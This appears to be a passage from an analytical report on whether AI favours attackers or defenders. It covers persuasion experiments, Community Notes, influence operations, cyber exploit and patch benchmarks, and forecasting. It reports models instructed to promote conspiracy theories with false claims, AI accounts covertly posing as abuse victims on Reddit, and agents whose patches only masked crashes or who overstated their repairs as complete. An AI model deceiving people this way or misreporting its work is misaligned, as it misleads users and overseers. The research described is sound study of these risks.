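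Detectors can make this worse, because wrongly flagging a real recording could help someone deny it. In the base-rate example, the detector wrongly flagged 495 real items. Signed capture helps by giving an honest photographer evidence that a photo is genuine. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), a Japanese article about a provenance summit in Tokyo, describes how C2PA's role is shifting from exposing fakes to proving that footage is real, with Ukraine's public broadcaster as the main example.

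A newsroom can benefit from signing its own footage before others adopt the standard. But if audiences come to expect a signature, they may start to distrust witnesses whose phones are too old to provide one, and nobody can add a capture signature to existing recordings.

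## Persuasion: the same skill used to correct and to mislead

A chatbot that can persuade people to drop false beliefs can usually persuade them to adopt false beliefs too, because both take the same skills, mainly recalling relevant facts (or inventing plausible ones) and answering objections immediately. Attackers and defenders therefore get the capability at the same time, so the head start $h$ is zero. The exposure period is the time a correction takes to reach the people who need it.

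Restricting the best models would do little to change this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, took an open-weight Llama model small enough to run on a laptop and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised its effect on people's political opinions from about 6 points to about 9 on a 100-point scale, close to the effect of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, so a laptop couldn't have run the whole system. Who benefits first depends more on who deploys such a model and who will listen to it, and perhaps on whether true arguments work better than false ones.

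### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence for the defensive use comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that specific evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. According to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false.

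Many of these theories were decades old, so the model could draw on decades of rebuttals. A new rumour is a harder test. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. The first involved 472 people, 3 to 11 days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second involved 1,042 people, 6 to 8 days after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by 7.0 and 7.5 points out of 100, respectively, compared with people who talked to a model about something else. A plain list of the known facts reduced belief much less. When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model used less evidence and more often reminded people how little anybody knew.

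The later effects were mixed. When police arrested another gunman two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking model were less likely to think that the truth about him would stay hidden. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on what people believed about a church shooting soon afterwards. It is also hard to reach people before a rumour does. Within a week of the Trump shooting, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, though only 11% believed it.

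### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same method could also promote conspiracy theories. Over four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person a model that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The instructions allowed the models to lie in every row of the table except the third.

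| Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief after it argued for | Change in belief after it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to stay accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |

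GPT-4o changed people's belief in the theory by about the same amount in either direction unless it had to stay accurate. Its ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard version tried to promote the theory 97% of the time. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 tried to promote it in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against it instead, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. A developer can evidently build a model that resists this use, but the other three developers hadn't, and people running an open-weight model can choose one that complies.

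Telling GPT-4o to stay accurate made it almost two-thirds less effective at misleading people and barely reduced its ability to correct them. This was partly because in about 15% of conversations it never really argued for the theory, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect.

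### Whether truth helps

Defenders would have a clear advantage if every model had to stay accurate, but attackers write their own instructions and have no reason to ask for accuracy.

A more hopeful argument is that models persuade mainly with facts, and more facts support true claims than false ones. The first claim is well supported. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4 points, and appealing to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

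But claims don't have to be true to persuade people. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining every persuasive technique would move people 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Gemini 3 Pro moved people 16 points towards conspiracy theories, and nearly nine in ten of its claims were false.

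Lies also don't seem to persuade people better than the truth. David Rand, who worked on both sets of experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling a Llama model to make up information, which didn't make it more persuasive. The test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy varied more in the conspiracy experiments, where Gemini made false claims more than twice as often as Claude and persuaded people less, though the two models differ in many other ways.

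A model can also mislead people with true statements. Most of GPT-4o's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate, and in the first two experiments the most accurate quarter of its conversations still raised belief in them by about 11 points. The model selected true facts that pointed towards a false conclusion, so a fact-checker who looked up each claim separately would find little wrong.

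Truth did help in other ways. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Corrections also worked well. After misleading people, the researchers had the model admit the deception and rebut its own false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Suppose that a share $s$ of misled people get a correction like this and the rest keep their new belief. Average belief then changes by

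$$13.6 - 19.2\,s,$$

which is zero when $s$ is about 71%. So even a correction stronger than the original deception has to reach most of the people deceived. Outside a laboratory, those people seldom hear a confession from whoever misled them, let alone within minutes.

Truth had its biggest advantage in what people were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, they raised the share who would post in its favour by about 9 points each, which was not quite statistically significant. If people behave like this on real platforms, corrections should spread further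 than deceptions, although someone with a thousand fake accounts can post deceptions without persuading anyone else to share them.

### Who agrees to listen

Researchers recruited and paid people for these conversations. A convinced believer at home has little reason to open a debunking chatbot, or to talk with it for ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the most important limit on persuasive AI of any kind, since it is hard to get people to have the long, fact-filled conversations that work best.

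A manipulator can often use AI to persuade people without their consent. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people invite others to challenge their opinions, without telling anyone. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. A draft paper reported that they changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters. After an outcry the researchers decided not to publish, so outsiders have never properly checked the figure. The forum's users are also unusually willing to change their minds. Still, the experiment shows that AI accounts could take part in a real debate for months without users or moderators stopping them.

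Whoever runs a popular chatbot can reach even more people. In May 2025, xAI's Grok started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. That case was clumsy enough for users to notice within hours, but a slight bias in how a chatbot describes two candidates would be much harder to spot.

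People can get political advice from AI without seeking it out. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race, while twice as many had already received election information in an AI search summary. By comparison, NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* gives an estimate of 650,000 political questions to chatbots a week, or less than one for every 200 registered voters.

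The average effect on a population is roughly

$$\text{share reached} \times \text{share who pay attention} \times \text{shift}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health agency offers everyone a chatbot that shifts its users' beliefs by 12 points, and 1% of people use it. Average belief moves by 0.12 points. If a network of fake accounts shifts its readers' beliefs by only 1 point, but 30% of the public read its posts, average belief moves by 0.3 points, more than twice as much.

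Static messages can be fairly persuasive too. Hackenburg and colleagues report that reading 200 words by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. A propagandist may therefore lose little persuasive effect by posting text instead of holding conversations.

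#### Cheap skilled labour

Skilled persuaders have also long been scarce, and AI removes that limit for both sides. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models moved people 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Coaching the debaters with the model that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly.

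The models' advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

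Campaigns have begun to use AI persuasion openly. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate's style and text thousands of voters at once, while recording what each voter wants. A fact-checking organisation could use similar bots, but only with people who answer its messages.

### AI-written notes on X

One defence avoids the problem of consent by putting the correction next to the falsehood. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes, short sourced notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to run AI systems that propose notes, though people still decide which ones appear.

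Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these systems, the Community Writer, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, so they are reporting on their own product. In June 2026, the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes and 52% of those that X showed. It used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes its notes when early ratings are poor. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the daily number of displayed notes, whether written by people or AI, rose by 86%. Of the posts that received a note, 42% had one only because an AI system had proposed it.

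Li and Bakker (2026) provide independent evidence in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They built their own AI writer, ran it on X for three months, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote about the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The AI notes had a smaller advantage among raters at the political extremes, and little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where a writer has few authoritative sources to cite.

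Even so, X showed only 13% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so most of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. The Community Writer has since become faster. When it and another writer both wrote notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. But half of the posts in its largest feed were already more than three hours old when they arrived.

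Those hours matter because a note can't undo what people have already seen. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears. If half of a post's reposts have happened by then, the note prevents 23% of the total. Coverage is also small. By the figures in the same paper, the Community Writer got notes shown on about 3,600 posts in four weeks, or about 130 a day across all of X.

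As with software flaws, AI has sped up writing notes more than checking them. X won't show a note until it has about ten ratings, all from volunteers, and 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a feature from February 2026 in which X has tried using volunteers' time differently. Grok drafts a note, and volunteers improve it through ratings and suggestions.

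Human ratings protect the system from a single operator flooding it with misleading notes, but they measure agreement across political lines, not accuracy. Notes that win this agreement are usually accurate, and researchers found that 97% of the Covid-19 vaccine notes they examined were entirely so. But when both sides share a mistake, raters could reject a correct note.

### Helping a group find common ground

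AI can also help people reason together without pushing them towards a particular answer. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Science* their tests of a system called the "Habermas Machine". Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a divisive British political question. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

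More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the process. The mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive and no professional training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the system would do against an experienced mediator. Participants also had to volunteer their time, as they do for debunking. Whoever runs such a system chooses the question and could favour drafts that lean one way, and a group might find this hard to notice if everyone was fairly happy with the result.

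### Influence operations and their audiences

Most of the covert campaigns that AI companies have caught reached few people. In May 2024 OpenAI described five such operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write posts and comments. It rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for content that provokes a policy response or violence. None scored above 2. The models made text easier to produce, but the operators already had plenty of it and still lacked a real audience.

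Such operations are now more ambitious. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that foreign operators have used ChatGPT and Claude to plan whole propaganda campaigns, and that officials also worry about attempts to influence what chatbots say. Russia's efforts before the American midterm elections included AI-generated disinformation, according to *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (NV, 2026). Meanwhile, people who spoke to DiMolfetta (2026) for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* described weakening cooperation between defenders in the federal government, the states and industry.

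A case from Texas suggests how an influence operation that lacks an audience might still reach voters. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. A voter who would have ignored an unknown account might believe the same claim from a search engine. Nobody has published a count of how many voters saw those answers, so we can't tell whether the problem was serious or limited to a few bad replies.

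Open political advertising is easier to track. According to Xinhua, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 campaign by October. Spending on them exceeded $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Part of that increase probably comes from better detection. Spending also measures only how widely campaigns placed the advertisements, and many were familiar attacks with AI-made pictures.

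The evidence is therefore more complete for Community Notes than for influence operations. Researchers can count notes, ratings and views, and estimate the effect on reposts, while the public mostly learns only what the influence operators produced. The small audiences measured are reassuring about the campaigns that companies caught early, but they don't show how many people the missed campaigns reached.

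### From experiments to elections

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Nature*, came closest to testing AI persuasion in an election. They had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 vote. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the results: preferences moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Effects were often larger elsewhere. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases across experiments in four countries. Models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries where they were tested in national elections, even though the researchers had told every model to stick to facts.

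The effect of 2 to 3 points is larger than that of ordinary political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai put at less than one percentage point, but these participants had agreed to a conversation, while an advertisement reaches people who are doing something else. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) points out that they also knew the AI would try to persuade them. If a campaign got 5% of voters to have such a conversation, moved them 3 points and kept a third of that until polling day, the average voter would have moved by 0.05 points. That could matter only in an extremely close race, and would matter even less if the other side was doing the same.

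Changing people's opinions doesn't necessarily change how they vote, either. In two experiments with 14,779 people, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that models could get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But effects on attitudes didn't predict effects on behaviour, and the best strategy for changing opinions was worse at getting people to act than all eight strategies designed for that purpose. Most research on AI persuasion measures only opinions, so it could overstate or understate what a campaign would achieve.

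A campaign could settle part of this by having bots text a random half of the voters on its list and comparing the two halves afterwards. American states keep public records of who voted, which would show any effect on turnout. Those records don't show whom people voted for, so researchers would have to ask voters about their choices.

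## Measuring and forecasting when each threshold is crossed

Researchers can test AI agents on both attack and defence by giving them a program with known flaws and asking them to find, exploit and patch the same ones, just as the conspiracy-theory experiments tested persuasion in both directions. If the flaws differ between tasks, a higher score for defence may only mean that the defence tasks were easier.

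### Attack and repair on the same flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of this kind, built from 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Companies had paid outsiders between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each flaw. One flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let a user delete another user's project. An agent passed the exploit task by deleting the other user's project, and the patch task by preventing the deletion while keeping the rest of the site working. In the detection task, it got no hint about what was wrong.

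Agents had up to three attempts at each task. The table shows the two models that the researchers ran both in a commercial coding tool and in a simpler agent of their own:

| Model and the software around it | Found | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in OpenAI's Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3 in the researchers' agent | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
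| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the researchers' agent | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The same models were much better at patching than at exploitation when they ran in coding tools, but slightly better at exploitation when they ran in the simpler agent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that coding tools help with editing files, which matters more for a patch than for an attack. A result that favours defence can therefore come from the software around a model.

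These models are now old. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, ran newer ones on 209 publicly known memory errors, and the results were less favourable to defenders:

| Model | Attacks that worked | Repairs that worked | Repair minus attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) | +7 points (−2 to 15) |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) | −11 points (−18 to −5) |
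| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) | −22 points (−38 to −7) |

GPT-5.5 scored 19 points higher than the older GPT-5.3-Codex on attack and one point higher on repair. If later models followed the same pattern, each release would help attackers more than defenders, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Heldt and colleagues also tested the models on five pieces of software whose flaws had no published solutions, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The models scored higher at repair in two and at attack in three. In a separate set of cryptographic tasks, they scored higher at repair in both environments. The scoring rules for the two roles differ, so the size of these gaps means little, but the changes in direction suggest that whether models do better at repair or attack depends on the kind of flaw.

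### What a passing patch proves

Most benchmarks accept a patch if a known attack stops working and the program still passes some tests. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks and applied stricter checks. The top three agents did much worse as the checks got harder:

| The patch has to | Top three agents |
|---|---|
| Stop the original crash | Over 97% |
| Also stop related crashes | 75–82% |
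| Also leave the program working correctly | About half |

A flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, shows how an agent can pass the first check and fail the others. The program used a wrong number when deciding whether to pack a function's arguments into a list, then crashed when it later tried to read a list that wasn't there. The developers corrected the number. An agent instead added a safeguard at the point of the crash. This stopped that crash but let other functions fail in the same way, and it sometimes made the program silently produce wrong answers.

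Checking only the original crash inflated the success rate across all 11 agents by a factor of 1.83. If that factor applied to BountyBench, o3's success rate for patching would fall from 90% to 49%, close to its 47.5% for exploitation. This correction is probably too large, because BountyBench also tested whether each system kept working. Still, lenient checks could account for most of the lead BountyBench shows for defence.

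A patch that removes a flaw may still change the program in a way its maintainers wouldn't accept. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a crash in PHP that a programmer could fix by rejecting inputs that mix numbers and text in a certain way. But PHP is supposed to accept some of those inputs, so the fix would break working websites. When Le and colleagues ran the original developers' tests for each repair on patches written by language models, pass rates were low and newer models did only slightly better.

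A real attacker can also read the patch and try again. In Heldt and colleagues' repeated contests, the attacking agent won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. A round also counted as an attacker's win if the defender's patch broke the program, so we can't tell how many patches the attacker got around. In a separate count, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 test intervals after the original had failed. The agents also judged their own work poorly. They described 12 repairs to the unpublished flaws as complete, but nine of those fell short of full marks.

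*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best current test of defence by itself. It consists of 250 copies of real projects with flaws inserted, and an agent has an hour to find and repair the flaws without knowing what they are or how many there are. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds 67.1% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 64.2% and the open-weight GLM-5.3 42.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reaches 57.6% at four cents per attempt, so a small organisation could afford to run it every day.

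Opus 5.5 solves 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but that figure is useful to defenders only if they can tell which attempt was right. Otherwise, the relevant figure is the share of tasks solved on all four attempts, which is 55% for GPT-6 Astra and 53% for Opus 5.5. The benchmark has no matching attack score, so it can't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

None of these tests includes installation, and a patch can help attackers until owners install it. *CyberBinGym* (2026) measures this by giving agents a vulnerable program without its source code. When an agent could also see the patched version, it succeeded in exploiting the program on five of 20 tasks, up from two. With standard protections switched on, the agent could repeat only two of 20 earlier successes.

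### Tests of attack alone

Offence is easier to score than defence, and most cyber benchmarks measure only offence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen of these benchmarks in June 2026, and only one was explicitly about defence. That one, from Microsoft, tests how well AI writes rules to detect intruders.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. An AI agent gets an input that triggers a flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs code the agent chooses. The agent proves success by retrieving a secret that only such code could reach. A second AI system then reads the agent's work to check that it used the intended flaw.

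*ExploitBench* (2026) tests agents on 41 flaws in the same JavaScript engine. It gives partial credit on a scale of 16 abilities, which include reading memory the agent shouldn't be able to read. The highest is running the agent's own code.

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated company networks that an agent has to take over from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

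| Test | Best results in spring 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Mythos Preview 17%, GPT-5.5 13% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview reached the top on 18 of 41 flaws | 100% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt with recent flaws | | 39.0% |
| "The Last Ones" | Mythos Preview 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | |
| "Cooling Tower", a second range | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 attempts | |

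The perfect score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The other two figures for that model come from a review by the Italian company noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt test uses flaws from the three months before it. Either these newer flaws are harder or the model had learnt from public accounts of the older ones, so 39% is a better guide than 100% to how well it handles unfamiliar flaws.

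ExploitGym scores also need careful interpretation, because some of its flaws can't lead to full control. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% can, which puts the highest possible score at around 65%. The definition of "attack" affects forecasts even more. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 96% of the memory errors in Heldt and colleagues' study, where it only had to trigger the flaw, for example by crashing the program. It scored 13% on ExploitGym, where it had to take control. A forecaster who uses the 96% figure will date the attack threshold much earlier than one who uses the 13% figure.

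AISI's ranges make attack look easier than it is in a well-run company because the agent starts inside the network, nobody is watching, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds a defending agent to similar simulations and reports that attackers succeed less often. In one run, a small defending model detected the intruder in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the small model changed no passwords and locked itself out after four hours.

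The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on harder targets and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%, and it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. With the other two scores at 100%, only the tests of evasion and hardened targets can still measure progress.

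#### Cyber time horizons

A test that gives only a percentage stops being useful once models score close to 100%. A time horizon stays useful for longer because researchers can keep adding longer tasks. AISI's cyber time horizon is the length of attack task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling time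 of 5.7 months since 2024.

AISI can no longer measure the time horizons of the best models. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old models with new ones. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

### How far ahead Mythos was

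Epoch AI combined its fifteen or so benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at nearly saturated tests, or at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

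The seven-month figure applies to exploiting flaws, because the index consists mostly of exploitation tests. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws that used source code, so it looked at the number of flaws reported. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing partners had just received free credits, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

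Newer benchmarks may help separate ability from spending. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), for example, has 344 bug-hunting tasks in two browser engines and the Linux kernel.

AI models can also become good at finding software flaws without becoming equally good at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 finds flaws at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 but is far behind at exploiting them, and that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for flaws but blocks it from scanning finished programs, testing networks or writing exploits. These limits favour defenders because defenders usually have their own source code, although anybody can read the source of open-source software. If other developers can do the same, they have some choice over which of the two thresholds is crossed first.

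### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic's two biological thresholds are similar. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework bases its thresholds on whether a model's help would add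 to expected harm on a severe scale.

None of these frameworks has a matching threshold for defence, such as a level of reliability at which a model can repair software unsupervised. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest. It rates a model's cyber risk as "Limited" if the model causes no material shift in the offence-defence balance and adds no material threat beyond comparable open-weight models. This definition allows for defensive benefits, but the benchmark behind the rating measures only autonomous attack.

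A company may have to restrict access to a model that scores high on attacks, but a high repair score doesn't require it to do anything. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber abilities first, and that defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A defensive threshold could require a company to start giving access to hospitals, for example, once a model repaired 90% of unfamiliar flaws on every attempt. No current model would meet that threshold, according to the CWE-bench figures.

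### A forecast, step by step

The following example forecasts how long attackers will have a particular ability before a matching defence is in place. Its inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the method works.

1. *Choose a measure.* AISI's cyber tasks are too short for current models, so the example uses METR's 50% time horizon for mostly software tasks, which was 27 hours in November 2026.
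2. *Set two thresholds.* Suppose that an attack and the repair that would prevent it each take a skilled person 40 hours. The attacker is content with a 10% success rate and the defender needs 90%. If an agent's chance of failing is constant throughout a task, the attacker needs a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and the defender needs one with a horizon of 263 hours.
3. *Fit the trend.* With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best public models passed 12 hours in about July 2026 and will pass 263 hours in about November 2027.
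4. *Add the delays.* The attacker waits 5.5 months for an equivalent open-weight model, the middle of AISI's range of four to seven, and gets it in late December 2026. The defender uses the best model at once but needs 69 days to patch the flaw and install the patch on half of the affected systems, which takes until late January 2028.
5. *Subtract.* Attackers have the ability for about 13 months before half of the systems are protected.

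If $T$ is the doubling time, $H_D$ and $H_A$ are the horizons that the defender and attacker need, $R$ is the time to patch and install, and $L$ is the open-weight lag, the exposure period is

$$\max\left(0,\; T \log_2 \frac{H_D}{H_A} + R - L\right).$$

Today's horizon isn't in the formula, so an error in METR's estimate of it wouldn't change the exposure period.

The last step is to carry the uncertainty through. Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

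| Change | Exposure period |
|---|---|
| None | 13 months |
| Defender needs only 50%, because good tests catch bad patches | 3 months |
| Defender needs 99% | 25 months |
| Doubling takes 5.7 months | 22 months |
| Open-weight models lag by 7 months | 11 months |
| Owner installs the patch a year after release | 23 months |

Where the attacker's threshold comes first, slower AI progress lengthens the exposure, because models take longer to get from that threshold to the defender's. If models haven't yet reached the attacker's threshold, slower progress also gives everyone more time before they do.

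If defenders need the model to be only 50% reliable, the doubling time is 3.6 months, the lag is seven months and installation is quick, the exposure lasts six weeks. If they need 99% reliability, the doubling time is 5.7 months, the lag is four months and there is a year's wait for installation, it lasts more than four years. A full forecast would draw each input at random from its plausible range several thousand times and report the spread of results. That spread would be narrower than the gap between these two cases, since the inputs are rarely all favorable or all unfavorable at once. But it would still depend heavily on how reliable defenders need the model to be, and there is little evidence about that.

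The example also assumes that attack and repair get easier at the same rate. Heldt and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 gives some reason to doubt this. With enough paired results, a forecaster could fit separate trends to attack and repair.

### How past forecasts did

AISI's figures can be used to test the method on a past event. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is about 50 minutes at 50% under the constant-hazard model. The task "The Last Ones" takes an expert about 20 hours. With the eight-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025, the method predicts that a model would reach a 50% chance of completing it in October 2028. With AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, the predicted date is July 2027. Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts by May 2026, more than a year before the earlier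 of these dates.

The two forecasts were therefore at least 29 and 14 months too late. Part of the error arose because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the range, 40 times the limit in its horizon tests. Anthropic's June forecast of when other companies would match Mythos was also too late.

Experts made a similar mistake about biology. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. It asked them when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the specialists expected this in 2030 or later. By the time the study came out, a test had shown that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team.

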